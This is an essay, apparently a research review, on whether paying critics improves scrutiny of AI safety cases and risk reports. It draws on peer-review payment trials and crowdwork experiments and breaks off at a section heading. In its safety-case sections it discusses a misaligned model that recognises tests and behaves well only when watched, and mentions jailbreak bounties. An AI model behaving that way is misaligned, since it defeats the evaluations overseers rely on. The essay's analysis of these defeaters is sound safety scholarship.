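# Do cash payments produce better criticism of AI safety plans and safety cases?

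## What is being criticised, and what a better critique is

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish documents arguing that those systems are safe enough to train, use or release. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as their designers intend, publish plans for problems that nobody has yet solved. Both kinds of document need readers who look for mistakes. Some of these readers are unpaid, while others receive a fee, a reward for each flaw they find, or a prize. Most of the evidence on whether payment improves criticism comes from outside AI, from journals that pay their reviewers, online piecework, software security, auditing and the courts. Applying that evidence to AI requires knowing what the AI documents contain and what would make a critique of them better.

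### The documents

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

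Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest version on 2 December. Its core is a table that matches AI capabilities to the company's responses. One row covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models at that level, Anthropic commits to maintaining classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), controls on who gets exemptions from them, and continual testing by people who try to get past them. A separate column lists recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone, so a critic has to check which column a statement is in before accusing the company of breaking a promise. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*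 (September 2026) shows a framework being applied. The company judged that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so, and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

A risk report is a company's published assessment of the risk its current models pose, including the argument for that assessment. Anthropic's policy calls for one every three to six months. Each must cover how models might cause a catastrophe, the test results, the safeguards, the risk that remains after them, and why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: misaligned AI (AI with aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders also review these reports. For instance, in its *Review of the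 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A risk report is a document that may contain such an argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and they later spread to fields including carmaking, healthcare and high-rise building. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

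The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report is a real example that comes fairly close. It has eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, and a list of limitations. Numbering the claims helps, but a claim that some harm is "low" or "somewhat unlikely" is still hard to prove wrong. A month later, the AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) complained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

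A research agenda is a plan for solving an alignment problem, together with the assumptions it depends on. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is roughly this kind of document, though it also covers security, safeguards and policy. One of the company's alignment goals is to systematically assess Claude's behaviour and propensities with the help of interpretability, a set of methods for studying a model's internal workings. A critic might ask whether those methods are good enough to catch what behavioural tests miss, because the plan is worth much less if they are not.

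Sometimes the company states its own assumptions. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of past goals, includes a plan from February 2026 to find jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) at least as well as all the outside participants in the company's reward programme combined. Anthropic said it had "moderate confidence" and a technical path in mind, but warned that progress might be hard to predict. It reported the goal complete in October. A critic writing in February could have checked only the reasoning, because there was no result yet, and critics of an agenda are usually in this position.

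### A short safety case and two objections to it

Writers on safety cases usually break them into claims, evidence and arguments. An argument in this sense, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), is the rule that bridges the gap between what we know or assume and the claim in question. "Inference" is a plainer word for the bridge. Here is a safety case in three sentences, cut down a good deal from the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report:

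- Claim: the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of its own.
- Evidence: neither testing nor the monitoring of its everyday use has turned up severe misalignment.
- Inference: a severely misaligned model would have given itself away, because the model is not capable of hiding such behaviour from its overseers.

Suppose a critic objects that "severe" is unclear, and asks whether it covers a model that deletes a colleague's files to finish a task sooner. The question is fair and the company should answer it. But the objection is shallow, because the company can answer it with a definition, and any sensible definition leaves the rest of the argument unchanged.

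Suppose a critic points out that the model may be able to tell a test from ordinary use, and may behave well whenever it suspects a test. We would then expect a clean record from a misaligned model as well as from a harmless one. This objection is a defeater, meaning a reason that, if true, undermines a claim or an inference in a safety case. Anthropic lists the possibility among the limitations of its report. It matters a great deal because many other claims depend on the same inference. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's walkthrough of the report posted on the forum LessWrong, identifies the most important of the eight claims as the one that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (the ability to undermine oversight on purpose), since many of the others assume it.

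An example with invented numbers shows what the defeater does. Suppose that before any testing there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is severely misaligned, and that a harmless model always passes. If the tests catch 90 per cent of misaligned models, a clean record lowers the chance of misalignment to about 1 per cent (0.10 × 0.10, divided by 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90). If the tests catch only 10 per cent, because misaligned models mostly recognise them as tests, the same record lowers it only to about 9 per cent. The defeater makes the clean record much weaker evidence of safety, without raising the chance of misalignment above the initial 10 per cent.

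So a critic can show that a safety case's argument fails and still believe its conclusion. METR took roughly this position on an Anthropic report of February 2026. It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish this.

How much a defeater weakens a safety case also depends on what else supports the conclusion. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for a worked safety case, sorted by the part of the case each one targets. Many of them would defeat a pure inability argument, which claims only that the model cannot do the harm. They matter less in this case because it also relies heavily on oversight and other safeguards. One entry is that two claims rest on the same indirect method of evaluation, so they may not support the conclusion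 independently. On this account, an open defeater marks a place where the case still needs evidence or argument, and does not mean that the case will fail.

An objection to an unclear term can also be deep. After Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, readers pointed out that its wording about AI doubling the rate of progress could mean twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. The company chose the progress reading in version 3.1 and said that the substance had not significantly changed. But doubling researchers' productivity need not double progress in capabilities, so a model could cross the threshold on one reading and fall short on the other. In a 2025 review of an Anthropic report, METR found one claim imprecise about which tasks it covered, and thought this had led the company to conclusions that might be overconfident. A reviewer can test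 whether an objection is deep by assuming it is right and checking how much of the conclusion still holds.

### Depth and candour

Depth is how far a critique addresses the claims on which the conclusion depends, rather than surface faults. Candour is the critic's willingness to report what they believe, including what the payer would dislike. Anthropic asks for both in its policy. Its outside reviewers are to judge whether a risk report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, say where they disagree with its key claims, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. The company also wants them to have incentives that make them "likely to be candid about their assessment of risks", and treats this as a separate requirement from expertise.

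Depth and candour should be judged separately, because a critique can have one without the other. Suppose a critic spends three weeks on the safety case above and finds that it depends entirely on whether the model can recognise a test, but presents this as a suggestion for future work because she hopes the company will hire her again. Her work is deep, but her report is not candid. Another critic might read only the summary and call the whole case a whitewash, which is candid but shallow because he hasn't addressed any of its claims.

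Payment could easily make criticism more thorough but less independent. A fee can give a critic more time to work through a long argument, but it may also make the critic want to please whoever is paying. A trial that measures only thoroughness therefore cannot settle whether payment is a good idea.

Candour is also much harder for outsiders to judge than depth. An expert can judge the depth of a critique from the text, but the text does not show what the critic chose to leave out. Disclosure helps a little. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and had redacted nothing. Such a statement covers what a company removes from a finished review, but readers can only infer what critics hold back while writing from what they know about the critics'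 incentives.

### Four ways to pay a critic

Suppose a foundation has $10,000 to spend on criticism of one safety case. It could pay five critics a flat fee of $2,000 each to deliver a critique, regardless of what the critique says or how good it is. Or it could offer a conditional fee, paying each critic the $2,000 only if the critique arrives on time and meets a quality standard.

A bounty is a payment for each verified flaw, usually larger for more serious flaws. It might be $200 for a wrong figure and $5,000 for a flaw that defeats the main inference. Anthropic's reward programme for jailbreaks works this way, and is open to anyone who can find a technique that worries the company. Finally, the foundation could hold a prize contest, which many critics can enter but which pays only those whose critiques the judges rank highest.

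These arrangements differ greatly in what they pay a critic who finds nothing wrong. On a flat fee, she can read the safety case carefully, report that it is sound and collect her $2,000. Under a bounty, the same week of work earns her nothing, which gives her a reason to find a flaw. In a contest, she may find a real flaw and still earn nothing because a rival found a bigger one. The flat fee is the only arrangement the foundation can run without someone to judge the critiques. Payers can combine the arrangements, for example by adding a bounty to a modest flat fee.

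### Better critics or harder work

If critiques improve after a payer introduces a fee, the same critics may have worked harder (an effort effect), or different people may have taken part (a selection effect). Suppose there are ten unpaid critics, five who write critiques worth 2 points out of 5 and five who write critiques worth 4, so the average is 3. If the fee attracts five specialists who would have scored 4 with or without pay, and they replace the weaker five, the average rises to 4 even though nobody has tried harder.

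Researchers can separate selection from effort by recruiting critics first and then randomly choosing whom to pay. If few critics drop out, any difference between the groups must come from what people do after agreeing to take part. If the invitation mentions the money, the result combines the money's effect on who takes part with its effect on how hard they work. A payer may want to know that combined effect, but it does not show that money makes a given person a better critic.

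If a fee improves critiques through selection, by attracting better critics, the company might have got the same improvement for less money by inviting better critics directly. If the fee draws a specialist away from somebody else's safety case, the total amount of good criticism doesn't increase. A fee may also attract people who want the money but know little about the subject, and it doesn't help recruit experts whose employers forbid outside payments.

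### How studies measure quality

Studies of paid criticism need some way to score it. They mostly use one of these:

- An editor's rating: the person who asked for the critique, or an independent reader, marks it for thoroughness and usefulness.
- Errors planted in advance: researchers put known mistakes into a document and count how many each critic reports.
- Verified flaws: a judge checks the faults that critics report and counts only the real ones.
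- Change: researchers look at whether the criticised party altered its document, its plan or its decision.

Counting the changes a company makes in response to criticism can overstate the value of shallow criticism. A company can reword a definition quickly and easily, whereas answering a defeater of the safety case's main inference may require months of new tests or a decision the company does not want to make. None of these measures captures candour, because a critic who spots the decisive flaw and keeps quiet gets the same score as one who never noticed it.

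## What happens when journals pay their reviewers

A few academic journals have paid some of their reviewers and not others, and compared the results. Reviewers are specialists, most of them unpaid, whom an editor asks to report on a paper's faults and recommend that the journal accept it, reject it or ask for changes. The work is fairly close to criticising a safety case, since a reviewer has to find out whether a long technical argument holds up. But the money comes from the journal rather than the author under review, and an editor has little reason to resent a harsh report. We can therefore learn something about effort and speed from these journals, but much less about candour.

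Three journals have published figures on paying reviewers. The Journal of Public Economics paid reviewers for meeting a deadline, Critical Care Medicine paid for any completed review, and Biology Open pays only for reviews that are both prompt and good enough. All three got their reviews sooner, though in one case by only a day. None has shown that paid reviewers examine a paper's argument more closely.

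### A gift card for meeting a deadline

*What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (Chetty, Saez and Sándor, 2014) reports the largest of these trials, which involved 1,500 referees (reviewers) at the Journal of Public Economics and ran for 20 months from February 2010. The researchers randomly assigned each referee to one of four groups, and the editors chose referees without knowing their groups. The first group had the journal's usual 45-day deadline, and the second had 28 days. The third also had 28 days, and received a $100 Amazon gift card for meeting the deadline. The fourth had 45 days, but learned from the invitation that the publisher would post their turnaround times online under their names.

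| Group | Invitations accepted | Median time to report |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 67.6% | 48 days |
| 28 days | 64.1% | 36 days |
| 28 days, with $100 for meeting the deadline | 72.0% | about 28 days |
| 45 days, with times posted by name | 61.1% | about 46 days |

The two groups given a 28-day deadline differed only in whether they were paid. Payment cut the median review time by eight days, and 66 per cent of the paid referees met the deadline, compared with 36 per cent of the unpaid ones. But the shorter deadline alone had saved 12 days at no cost. Reminders also mattered. Nearly half of the paid referees submitted their reports in the final week, after an email that mentioned the gift card again.

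Offering money made referees about 12 per cent more likely to accept an invitation, so the paid group might have contained faster people. To check this, Chetty and colleagues made the worst-case assumption that the extra referees were the fastest in the group, and removed them. Of those who remained, 61 per cent still met the deadline, so most of the gain in speed must have been an effort effect, with people working sooner than they otherwise would have. The researchers made no such calculation for the quality of the reports.

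They also looked for crowding out, in which offering money for a task weakens a person's other motives for doing it. A referee who reviews out of duty might start to see the work as a badly paid job, and do it less willingly once the pay stops. So the journal ended the payments in May 2011 and followed the same group until October. These referees did not become slower than those given the 28-day deadline without pay, and they accepted invitations about as often (64.1 per cent against 65.4). Nearly half of those who accepted had received no invitation while the money was on offer, but excluding them made little difference. This is reassuring for anyone planning a temporary fee, although Squazzoni, Bravo and Takács (2013) had drawn a more negative conclusion about payment from a laboratory game that imitated peer review.

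In theory, paying referees for speed could lower the quality of their reports, because workers rewarded for one part of a job may neglect the rest. The gift card depended only on the submission date. Chetty and colleagues found that editors followed referees' recommendations about equally often in all four groups, but reports in the paid group were about 100 words, or 11 per cent, shorter. Reports were also shorter in the group whose review times the publisher would post, but not in the group that only had a tighter deadline. Referees who stood to gain $100 or a good reputation by finishing early seem to have left out some detail.

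It is hard to say whether the missing 100 words mattered. They could have been a list of typing errors or a doubt about the paper's main assumption. The other measure is not much more informative, because a referee may recommend rejection after finding a fatal flaw or just because the topic seems dull, and an editor may well follow the recommendation in either case. Referees earned nothing extra for examining a paper more thoroughly, so the trial is a poor test of paying for thoroughness, though it is a fair test of paying for speed.

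The payment also had more effect on referees without tenure (a permanent academic post). Of these, 78 per cent met the paid deadline, compared with 58 per cent of tenured referees. Tenured professors responded more to the prospect of having their review times published. If the best critics of a safety case are mostly senior people with good salaries, a fee of this size may influence them less than it influences their junior colleagues.

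### $250 for any finished review

Cotton, Alam and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a flat fee in *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*. From September 2023 to March 2024, the journal Critical Care Medicine alternated between fortnights in which every invitation to review a paper offered $250 for a completed review and fortnights in which none did. It sent 715 invitations, 414 of them with the offer. This is not quite a random trial, because the offer depended on the date of the invitation, but it works nearly as well provided that paid and unpaid fortnights did not differ in some other way.

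Reviewers delivered reviews for 49.8 per cent of the paid invitations and 42.2 per cent of the unpaid ones. If payment had no effect, a gap this large would occur about one time in 25. The share who accepted rose by less, from 47.8 to 52.7 per cent, and that difference could easily be chance. Some of the benefit came after acceptance, since about 94 per cent of the paid reviewers who accepted delivered a review, against 88 per cent of the unpaid. Paid reviews arrived in 11 days instead of 12.

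These effects are small compared with the journal's ordinary variation. *Effect of incentives on peer review completion* (Maslove and Cotton, 2025), a supplement to the trial, reports that 54 per cent of invitations led to a completed review in the first half of 2023, before the trial began. That is higher than the rate in either half of the trial.

A flat fee is also an expensive way to get extra reviews, because it goes to everyone who submits one, including people who would have reviewed for free. The 206 paid reviews cost $51,500. At the unpaid rate, the same 414 invitations would have produced about 175 reviews, so the journal got roughly 31 extra reviews at about $1,600 each. *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, a conference summary of the trial, estimates that paying every reviewer would cost nearly $150,000 a year. Cotton told Chagas (2025), in *Peer review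 in the spotlight*, that the benefits were probably too small to justify this cost at most journals, though payment might make sense at the height of a pandemic, when speed matters more.

The calculation might be different for an AI safety case, because there may be only a handful of people able to criticise it well, and $1,600 to get one more of them would be cheap. But that depends on the extra reviewer being one of them, which this trial gives little reason to expect or to doubt. The journal's editors scored reviews out of 100, and the median was 75 both with and without payment.

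### Biology Open's contracted reviewers

Biology Open has gone furthest in tying pay to quality. Its editor-in-chief, Daniel Gorelick, and his colleague Alejandra Clark started with a pilot in the second half of 2024, which they described in *Fast & Fair peer review* (2025). The journal recruited 80 reviewers in advance, signed contracts with them, and used them for the 20 manuscripts that went to two of its ten academic editors.

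The pilot compared two ways of paying reviewers, described in *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (European Association of Science Editors, 2025). Freelance reviewers received £220 per manuscript. Reviewers on a retainer received £600 a quarter and had to review whatever the journal sent them, up to three manuscripts. The retainer therefore came to £200 a review if the journal sent three manuscripts and £600 if it sent one. Gorelick and Clark concluded that the freelance arrangement was better value.

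An editor graded every review 0, 50 or 100. Helpful reviews got 100, and reviewers who got 50 would receive advice on how to improve. A reviewer who got 0 would lose the fee and any future invitations. Every review scored 100. Authors received a first decision an average of 4.6 working days after submitting.

The pilot cost between £50,000 and £60,000, of which £16,820 went to the reviewers. Lawyers drew up the contracts for £5,815, and most of the rest paid for staff and new software. Much of this was a one-off expense, but a budget for a conditional fee would still need to cover the people who run the scheme and judge the work, who may cost more than the critics at first.

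In spring 2025 the journal made paid review the normal route for new submissions. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* reports the main figures from a second preprint, which Gorelick and Clark posted in June 2026. The fee was still £220 and still depended on a timely review of adequate quality. Reviewers accepted 67 per cent of paid invitations and 23 per cent of unpaid ones. Of those who accepted, 98 per cent of paid reviewers and 87 per cent of unpaid reviewers completed the review, so 100 invitations produced about 66 paid reviews or 20 unpaid ones. The average time to a first decision was 5.5 working days under the new system and 37.7 under the old.

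Editors also gave fewer low scores to the paid reviews. In an interview with Wilson (2026) in *ECR Asks*, Gorelick said he personally thought quality had risen but had not yet done the statistics. The journal accepted 59 per cent of the manuscripts with paid reviews and 61 per cent of the others, so there is no sign that paid reviewers were more lenient. These rates don't show whether paid reviewers caught more mistakes, since two groups of reviewers can let through the same number of papers and miss different things.

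### Pay was only one of the changes

The gap between 67 and 23 per cent is far bigger than any at Critical Care Medicine, where reviewers received a similar sum. A likely reason is that Biology Open's paid reviewers had volunteered in advance. The publisher's page for applicants, The Company of Biologists' *Fast and fair peer review*, asks for a PhD and ideally at least five years of research after it. Applicants must also promise to answer each invitation within one working day and deliver each review within four. People who have applied on those terms will accept invitations more often than people who haven't applied.

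The same screening could explain the better scores. Gorelick told Wilson that the journal looks for experienced scientists because they write better reviews. If they do, we would expect somewhat better scores from them even if the journal paid them nothing.

Biology Open's reviewers may have been fast partly because they had only four working days. At the Journal of Public Economics, a shorter deadline saved more time than the money did. Biology Open's figures don't show how fast its reviewers would have been with the same deadline and no fee. The fee may still have mattered, since busy scientists might refuse such a short deadline unless they were paid.

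The journal also didn't assign paid reviewers at random. In the pilot, two editors handled all the manuscripts with paid reviewers, and they may have been faster than their eight colleagues anyway. In 2025, as Gorelick (2026) explains in *Biology Open 2025*, a manuscript still went to unpaid reviewers if the journal had nobody under contract who knew the subject, or if one of the publisher's other journals had already reviewed and rejected it. Reviewers for unusual subjects are harder to find, so some of these manuscripts would probably have taken longer with or without a fee. Comparisons with earlier years have a different problem, because the journal began publishing the reviews of accepted papers in January 2025. Knowing that strangers may read their reviews gives reviewers a reason to take care, whether or not they are paid.

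The editors who graded the reviews probably knew which reviewers the journal was paying. Several researchers raised this about the pilot on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, and asked whether it had made the editors generous. It might have, because a grade of 0 would have cost a fellow scientist £220, and editors helping to test a new scheme may want it to succeed.

The journal could test the effect of the £220 fee by keeping the same reviewers and deadline, offering the fee for a random half of the manuscripts, and having the reviews graded by someone who doesn't know which manuscripts carried it. A foundation that plans to copy the fee but not the screening needs such a trial, though an editor who only wants prompt reviews does not.

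Some evidence suggests that the screening matters more. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) brings together 52 published experiments at journals, conferences and funding agencies, and argues that evaluations depend mainly on who the reviewers are and what they know. Many of the other changes researchers tried affected reviewers' behavior, such as whether they took part, but had little effect on their conclusions. Gorelick would like to screen more directly, by giving each applicant an unpublished manuscript and comparing their review with a model one. Someone hiring critics of safety cases could do this with a short safety case whose main inference has a known defeater.

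### What an editor's score can miss

Even if an unbiased editor scored every review, the guide that editors used at Critical Care Medicine, which Maslove and Cotton reproduce, suggests that equal scores might not mean equal depth. A review earns between 71 and 80 if its comments help the editor to decide and it gives feedback on things like the writing and the figures. "Most decent reviews will fall in this range," according to the guide. Critiquing the methods first appears in the description for 81 to 90. Scores above 90 are for the rare reviewer who, for example, reruns the analysis or catches something important that everyone else missed.

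A review with the median score of 75 is therefore decent, but it need not seriously challenge the methods. For a safety case, we care more about the rare reviews at the top, which the median barely reflects. The middle half of the scores ran from 66 to 90 for paid reviews and from 70 to 85 for unpaid ones. The money may have produced a few more excellent reviews and a few more poor ones, or the difference could be noise. Editors scored only 205 of the 333 reviews, too few to tell.

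A trial of this size can easily miss a large effect. Suppose that 5 in every 100 unpaid reviewers find the decisive flaw in a paper, and that payment doubles this to 10 in 100. The median score would hardly move, and a researcher who compared 100 paid reviews with 100 unpaid ones would fail to detect the difference about three times in four. A finding of "no difference in quality" in a trial like this one is therefore compatible with either no improvement or a large improvement in the kind of criticism that matters most.

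Biology Open's three grades are even cruder. Every review in the pilot got the top grade, so the grades couldn't be used to distinguish a competent review from a brilliant one. The researchers on PREreview suggested using a more detailed questionnaire for assessing peer reviews, which van Rooyen, Black and Godlee published in 1999. They also asked whether an editor who didn't know how each paper was reviewed could do the scoring.

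Those changes would help, but editors can only give credit for what they recognise. They send papers to specialists because they can't check every technical point themselves. If all the reviewers overlook a fatal flaw, the editor will usually overlook it too, and may still score their reviews highly for clear and useful comments. A manager at an AI company could face the same problem when scoring two reviews of a safety case. Suppose one has 20 tidy corrections, and the other is a single paragraph arguing that the model can probably tell when it is being tested, so its clean record means little. Under the medical journal's guide, the corrections could score in the seventies. The paragraph deserves more than 90 if the objection is right and new, but a manager who didn't see why it mattered might put it in the fifties, where the guide places brief reviews with little justification.

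In nearly all research on peer review, including the trials of payment, researchers can't check reviewers' judgements against the true quality of the science. Nobody could observe that quality in the experiments Boudreau examined.

### Other venues, and what happens if everyone pays

Chetty and colleagues advised the American Economic Review, which already offered cash for prompt reports, to send referees reminders about the money. In 2015 Scientific Reports, a large general science journal, tried letting authors pay $750 for a decision within three weeks. An outside company found the referees and reportedly paid them $100 a review. According to Times Higher Education, 150 of the journal's editors pledged to resign if it adopted the system permanently.

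The Unjournal comes closer to what an AI safety funder might want, since it isn't choosing papers to publish. It pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science by writing criticism and rating each paper on seven criteria, with an uncertainty range for each rating. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) compared these evaluations with ones GPT-5 Pro produced in a single attempt, using the paid experts as an imperfect standard for judging the model. That is a reasonable way to study the model, but without a group of unpaid experts it can't show whether payment improved the human evaluations.

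All of these schemes also benefit from being unusual. An invitation with £220 attached stands out when every other journal offers nothing, but it might not if payment became common. *Will Paying Reviewers Ease the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026), a sceptical blog post, questions whether payment would still work at scale, since journals could end up bidding for the same people's time. Chetty and colleagues looked for an early sign of this by following their referees at 20 other journals from the same publisher. Referees who had been offered $100 were no slower at those journals than the other referees, and no less likely to accept an invitation.

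But about three-quarters of the referees who took part reviewed only one paper for the Journal of Public Economics during the main part of the trial, and most people can fit in one extra review without neglecting much else. Reviewers in a small field would be overloaded sooner. If several AI companies each wanted three weeks from the same dozen specialists, higher fees might determine which company got them first but do little to increase the amount of expert criticism.

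## How pay changes effort and accuracy

None of the journals paid more for an excellent review than for an adequate one, so their trials can't show whether people work better when better work earns more. Economists and psychologists have tested this many times, mostly with students and online pieceworkers on tasks that have a known right answer. Money often makes people try harder, but whether they also become more accurate depends on the task. Pay seems to improve hard reasoning, which a critic of a safety case needs, less than it improves careful checking.

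### One critic's choice, with invented numbers

A critic asked to review a safety case can decline, skim it in a day, or read it carefully over five days. Suppose her time is worth $400 a day, so skimming costs her $400 and careful reading costs $2,000. She also finds the subject interesting and gets enjoyment worth $100 from skimming or $700 from careful reading, so her net costs are $300 and $1,300. The table shows her expected pay minus these net costs under four offers.

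| Offer | Gain from skimming | Gain from careful reading | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$300 | −$1,300 | Declines |
| $2,000 flat fee | $1,700 | $700 | Skims |
| $4,000 flat fee | $3,700 | $2,700 | Skims |
| $500, plus $1,500 if the critique meets a standard | $350 | $550 | Reads carefully |

The last row assumes that a careful critique has a 90 per cent chance of meeting the standard and a skimmed one 10 per cent. The foundation spends $1,850 on average under that offer, which is less than the flat fee that bought a skim. Doubling the flat fee wouldn't change her choice here, because it adds the same amount to both columns. A flat fee gets her to take part, but she then does whichever job takes less effort.

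A bonus gives a reviewer a financial reason to read carefully only if it raises her expected pay by more than the extra effort is worth to her. Suppose she values the extra effort of reading carefully instead of skimming at $1,000. If careful reading raises her chance of the bonus by 80 percentage points, the bonus must exceed $1,250. If the judge passes 60 per cent of careful critiques and 40 per cent of skimmed ones, careful reading raises her chance by only 20 points, and the bonus must exceed $5,000. A payer with a bad judge may therefore do better to spend the money on a different judge than on a larger bonus.

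If she can have a language model write the quick critique at no cost to herself, and it passes half the time, the bonus must exceed $3,250 before careful reading is worth more to her. She might also use the model to speed up the careful reading, which would lower the bonus needed.

Some critics do careful work for a flat fee or for no pay. For example, a critic might care enough about the system's safety to value five days of careful reading at $2,200. If her time is worth $2,000, she comes out $200 ahead without any payment, and a flat fee gives her no reason to skim. A payer who can find people like her doesn't need to offer a bonus.

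Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, give a general version of this model. A worker chooses the quality of work, q, that maximises

p × P(base | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

where p is the basic pay, b is the bonus, and c(q) is the cost of producing work of that quality, which can be negative if the worker enjoys it. The two probabilities are the worker's own beliefs about the chance of receiving each payment. Standard economic models treat the basic pay as certain, but here the worker may fear losing it if the work is bad. Suppose the first critic thinks the foundation would refuse to pay for a skimmed critique six times in ten. The $2,000 "flat" fee is then worth $500 to her if she skims and $700 if she doesn't, so she reads carefully. A critic who expects the foundation to check her work, or hopes that it will hire her again, may treat a flat fee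 as a conditional one.

### Traffic pictures and typing errors

Researchers have tested many of these predictions on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. In 2009, Mason and Watts varied the pay there in two experiments. One task was to put jumbled traffic-camera pictures, taken two seconds apart, back in order. Watts said this was "actually quite difficult to do" in slow traffic, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*. Better-paid workers did more work but were no more accurate. Mason and Watts thought the pay had changed workers' idea of what the work was worth, so those who earned more felt no better rewarded.

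The method of payment mattered more than the amount. A quota, which pays workers only when they finish a set amount of work, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate, which pays for each item. This mildly supports paying for one complete critique rather than for a list of separate comments.

Ho and colleagues report that a 2011 comparison by Shaw, Horton and Chen found little difference in the quality of work produced under 14 incentive schemes. Four of the schemes paid for performance, but the bonus was only 3 cents on top of 30 cents. Only one of the four clearly changed performance compared with the control group, and it docked workers whose answers disagreed with other people's. A foundation could not safely copy that scheme, because it would penalize critics who see a flaw that everybody else has missed, and they may be the most valuable critics of a safety case.

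Ho and colleagues then ran their own experiments with larger bonuses. In the first, 1,000 workers proofread an article of 500 to 700 words to which the researchers had added 20 spelling mistakes. Everyone accepted the job for 50 cents before learning of any extra money, and the researchers then assigned them to groups at random, which should rule out a selection effect. Workers who could earn another dollar by finding 75 per cent of the mistakes that others found caught 1.3 more mistakes on average than those offered no bonus, a modest gain that was barely statistically significant.

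Workers who got the extra dollar unconditionally also found 1.3 more mistakes, but they cost $1.50 each, compared with 97 cents when the dollar depended on performance. The simple model with guaranteed pay can't explain why an unconditional dollar helped. Ho and colleagues attribute this to workers' fear of rejection, since a client on Mechanical Turk can refuse to pay for bad work and so damage the worker's approval rating. To test this, they promised some workers the basic pay for finding a single mistake. Among workers with no bonus, those with this promise found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it.

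Further trials varied the size of the bonus and the standard for earning it:

- Bonus size: 5 cents made little or no difference. Across the range tested, each extra dollar went with about 1.4 more mistakes found, with most of the gain coming before the bonus got large.
- Standard: asking for 25 or 75 per cent of the mistakes that others found helped by similar amounts. Asking for all of them did not clearly help, perhaps because some workers gave up.
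- Wording: workers who had to find "5 typos" found 1.9 fewer than workers who had to find 25 per cent. With 20 mistakes in the text, the two targets were nearly the same, but workers didn't know the total.

A payer who asks for "at least five flaws" might similarly get about five. However, the proofreaders with the fixed target read just as far down the page as the others.

*The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) found that the size of a performance bonus made no difference to quality or effort. But all the bonuses were large compared with the basic pay, at 4 to 32 cents on top of 1 cent, and every group was offered one, so even the smallest may have drawn most of the available effort. When workers did two similar tasks, they tried harder and did better if the bonus rose for the second, and did worse if it fell. A funder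 that starts with generous bonuses and then cuts them may also get worse criticism.

### When more effort finds more faults

Ho and colleagues also compared four tasks to see where performance pay helps. In one, people looked at 20 pairs of pictures and decided whether the two pictures in each pair were identical. A one-dollar bonus for getting 80 per cent right improved accuracy, and this time it worked better than paying everyone the extra dollar. Two of the others were copying out handwriting and transcribing speech from people with heavy accents, and performance pay did little or nothing for either.

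The handwriting result is easy to explain, because workers without a bonus already got 95 per cent of the words right. With accented speech, workers got only 75 per cent right, which left more room for improvement, but none of three bonus schemes made a clear difference. Workers probably couldn't make out the remaining words however hard they listened.

Time spent on the task followed the same pattern. Each additional minute was associated with 0.42 more spelling mistakes found and 0.17 more correct pairs of pictures, but workers who took longer on the handwriting and the accents did no better. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest paying a small group a fixed amount before offering any bonus, to see whether those who spend longer do better work. If they don't, a bonus will probably be wasted.

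A foundation could try this with safety cases that contain known defeaters. It would need to score the depth of criticism separately from the number of faults found. Critics given extra hours will almost certainly find more wrong figures and unclear terms, so the total could rise even if those who missed the main flaw on the first day still hadn't found it by the fifth. The comparison would also need critics of similar ability, since a slow critic may be thorough or may be struggling.

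Proofreading and picture-matching work well in experiments because a researcher can count the right answers. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* warns that findings on pay rates depend on having such an objective standard, and that much of what social scientists ask of people has none. Most criticism of safety cases also lacks one. A worker who knows that nobody can check an answer has less reason to work for a bonus, however large.

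Higher pay can also bring in different people, an effect that Ho and colleagues deliberately removed. Hassairi (2016), in *Test of the Shirking and Sorting Efficiency Wage Models*, measured both this effect and the effect on effort in an online market for American freelancers. Higher wages made people work harder and attracted more able workers, and the second effect was stronger. This fits Boudreau's conclusion that who the reviewers are matters most in peer review. An experiment that holds the workers constant may therefore understate the benefit of a higher fee, provided good critics are free to respond to it.

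### Hard problems and large rewards

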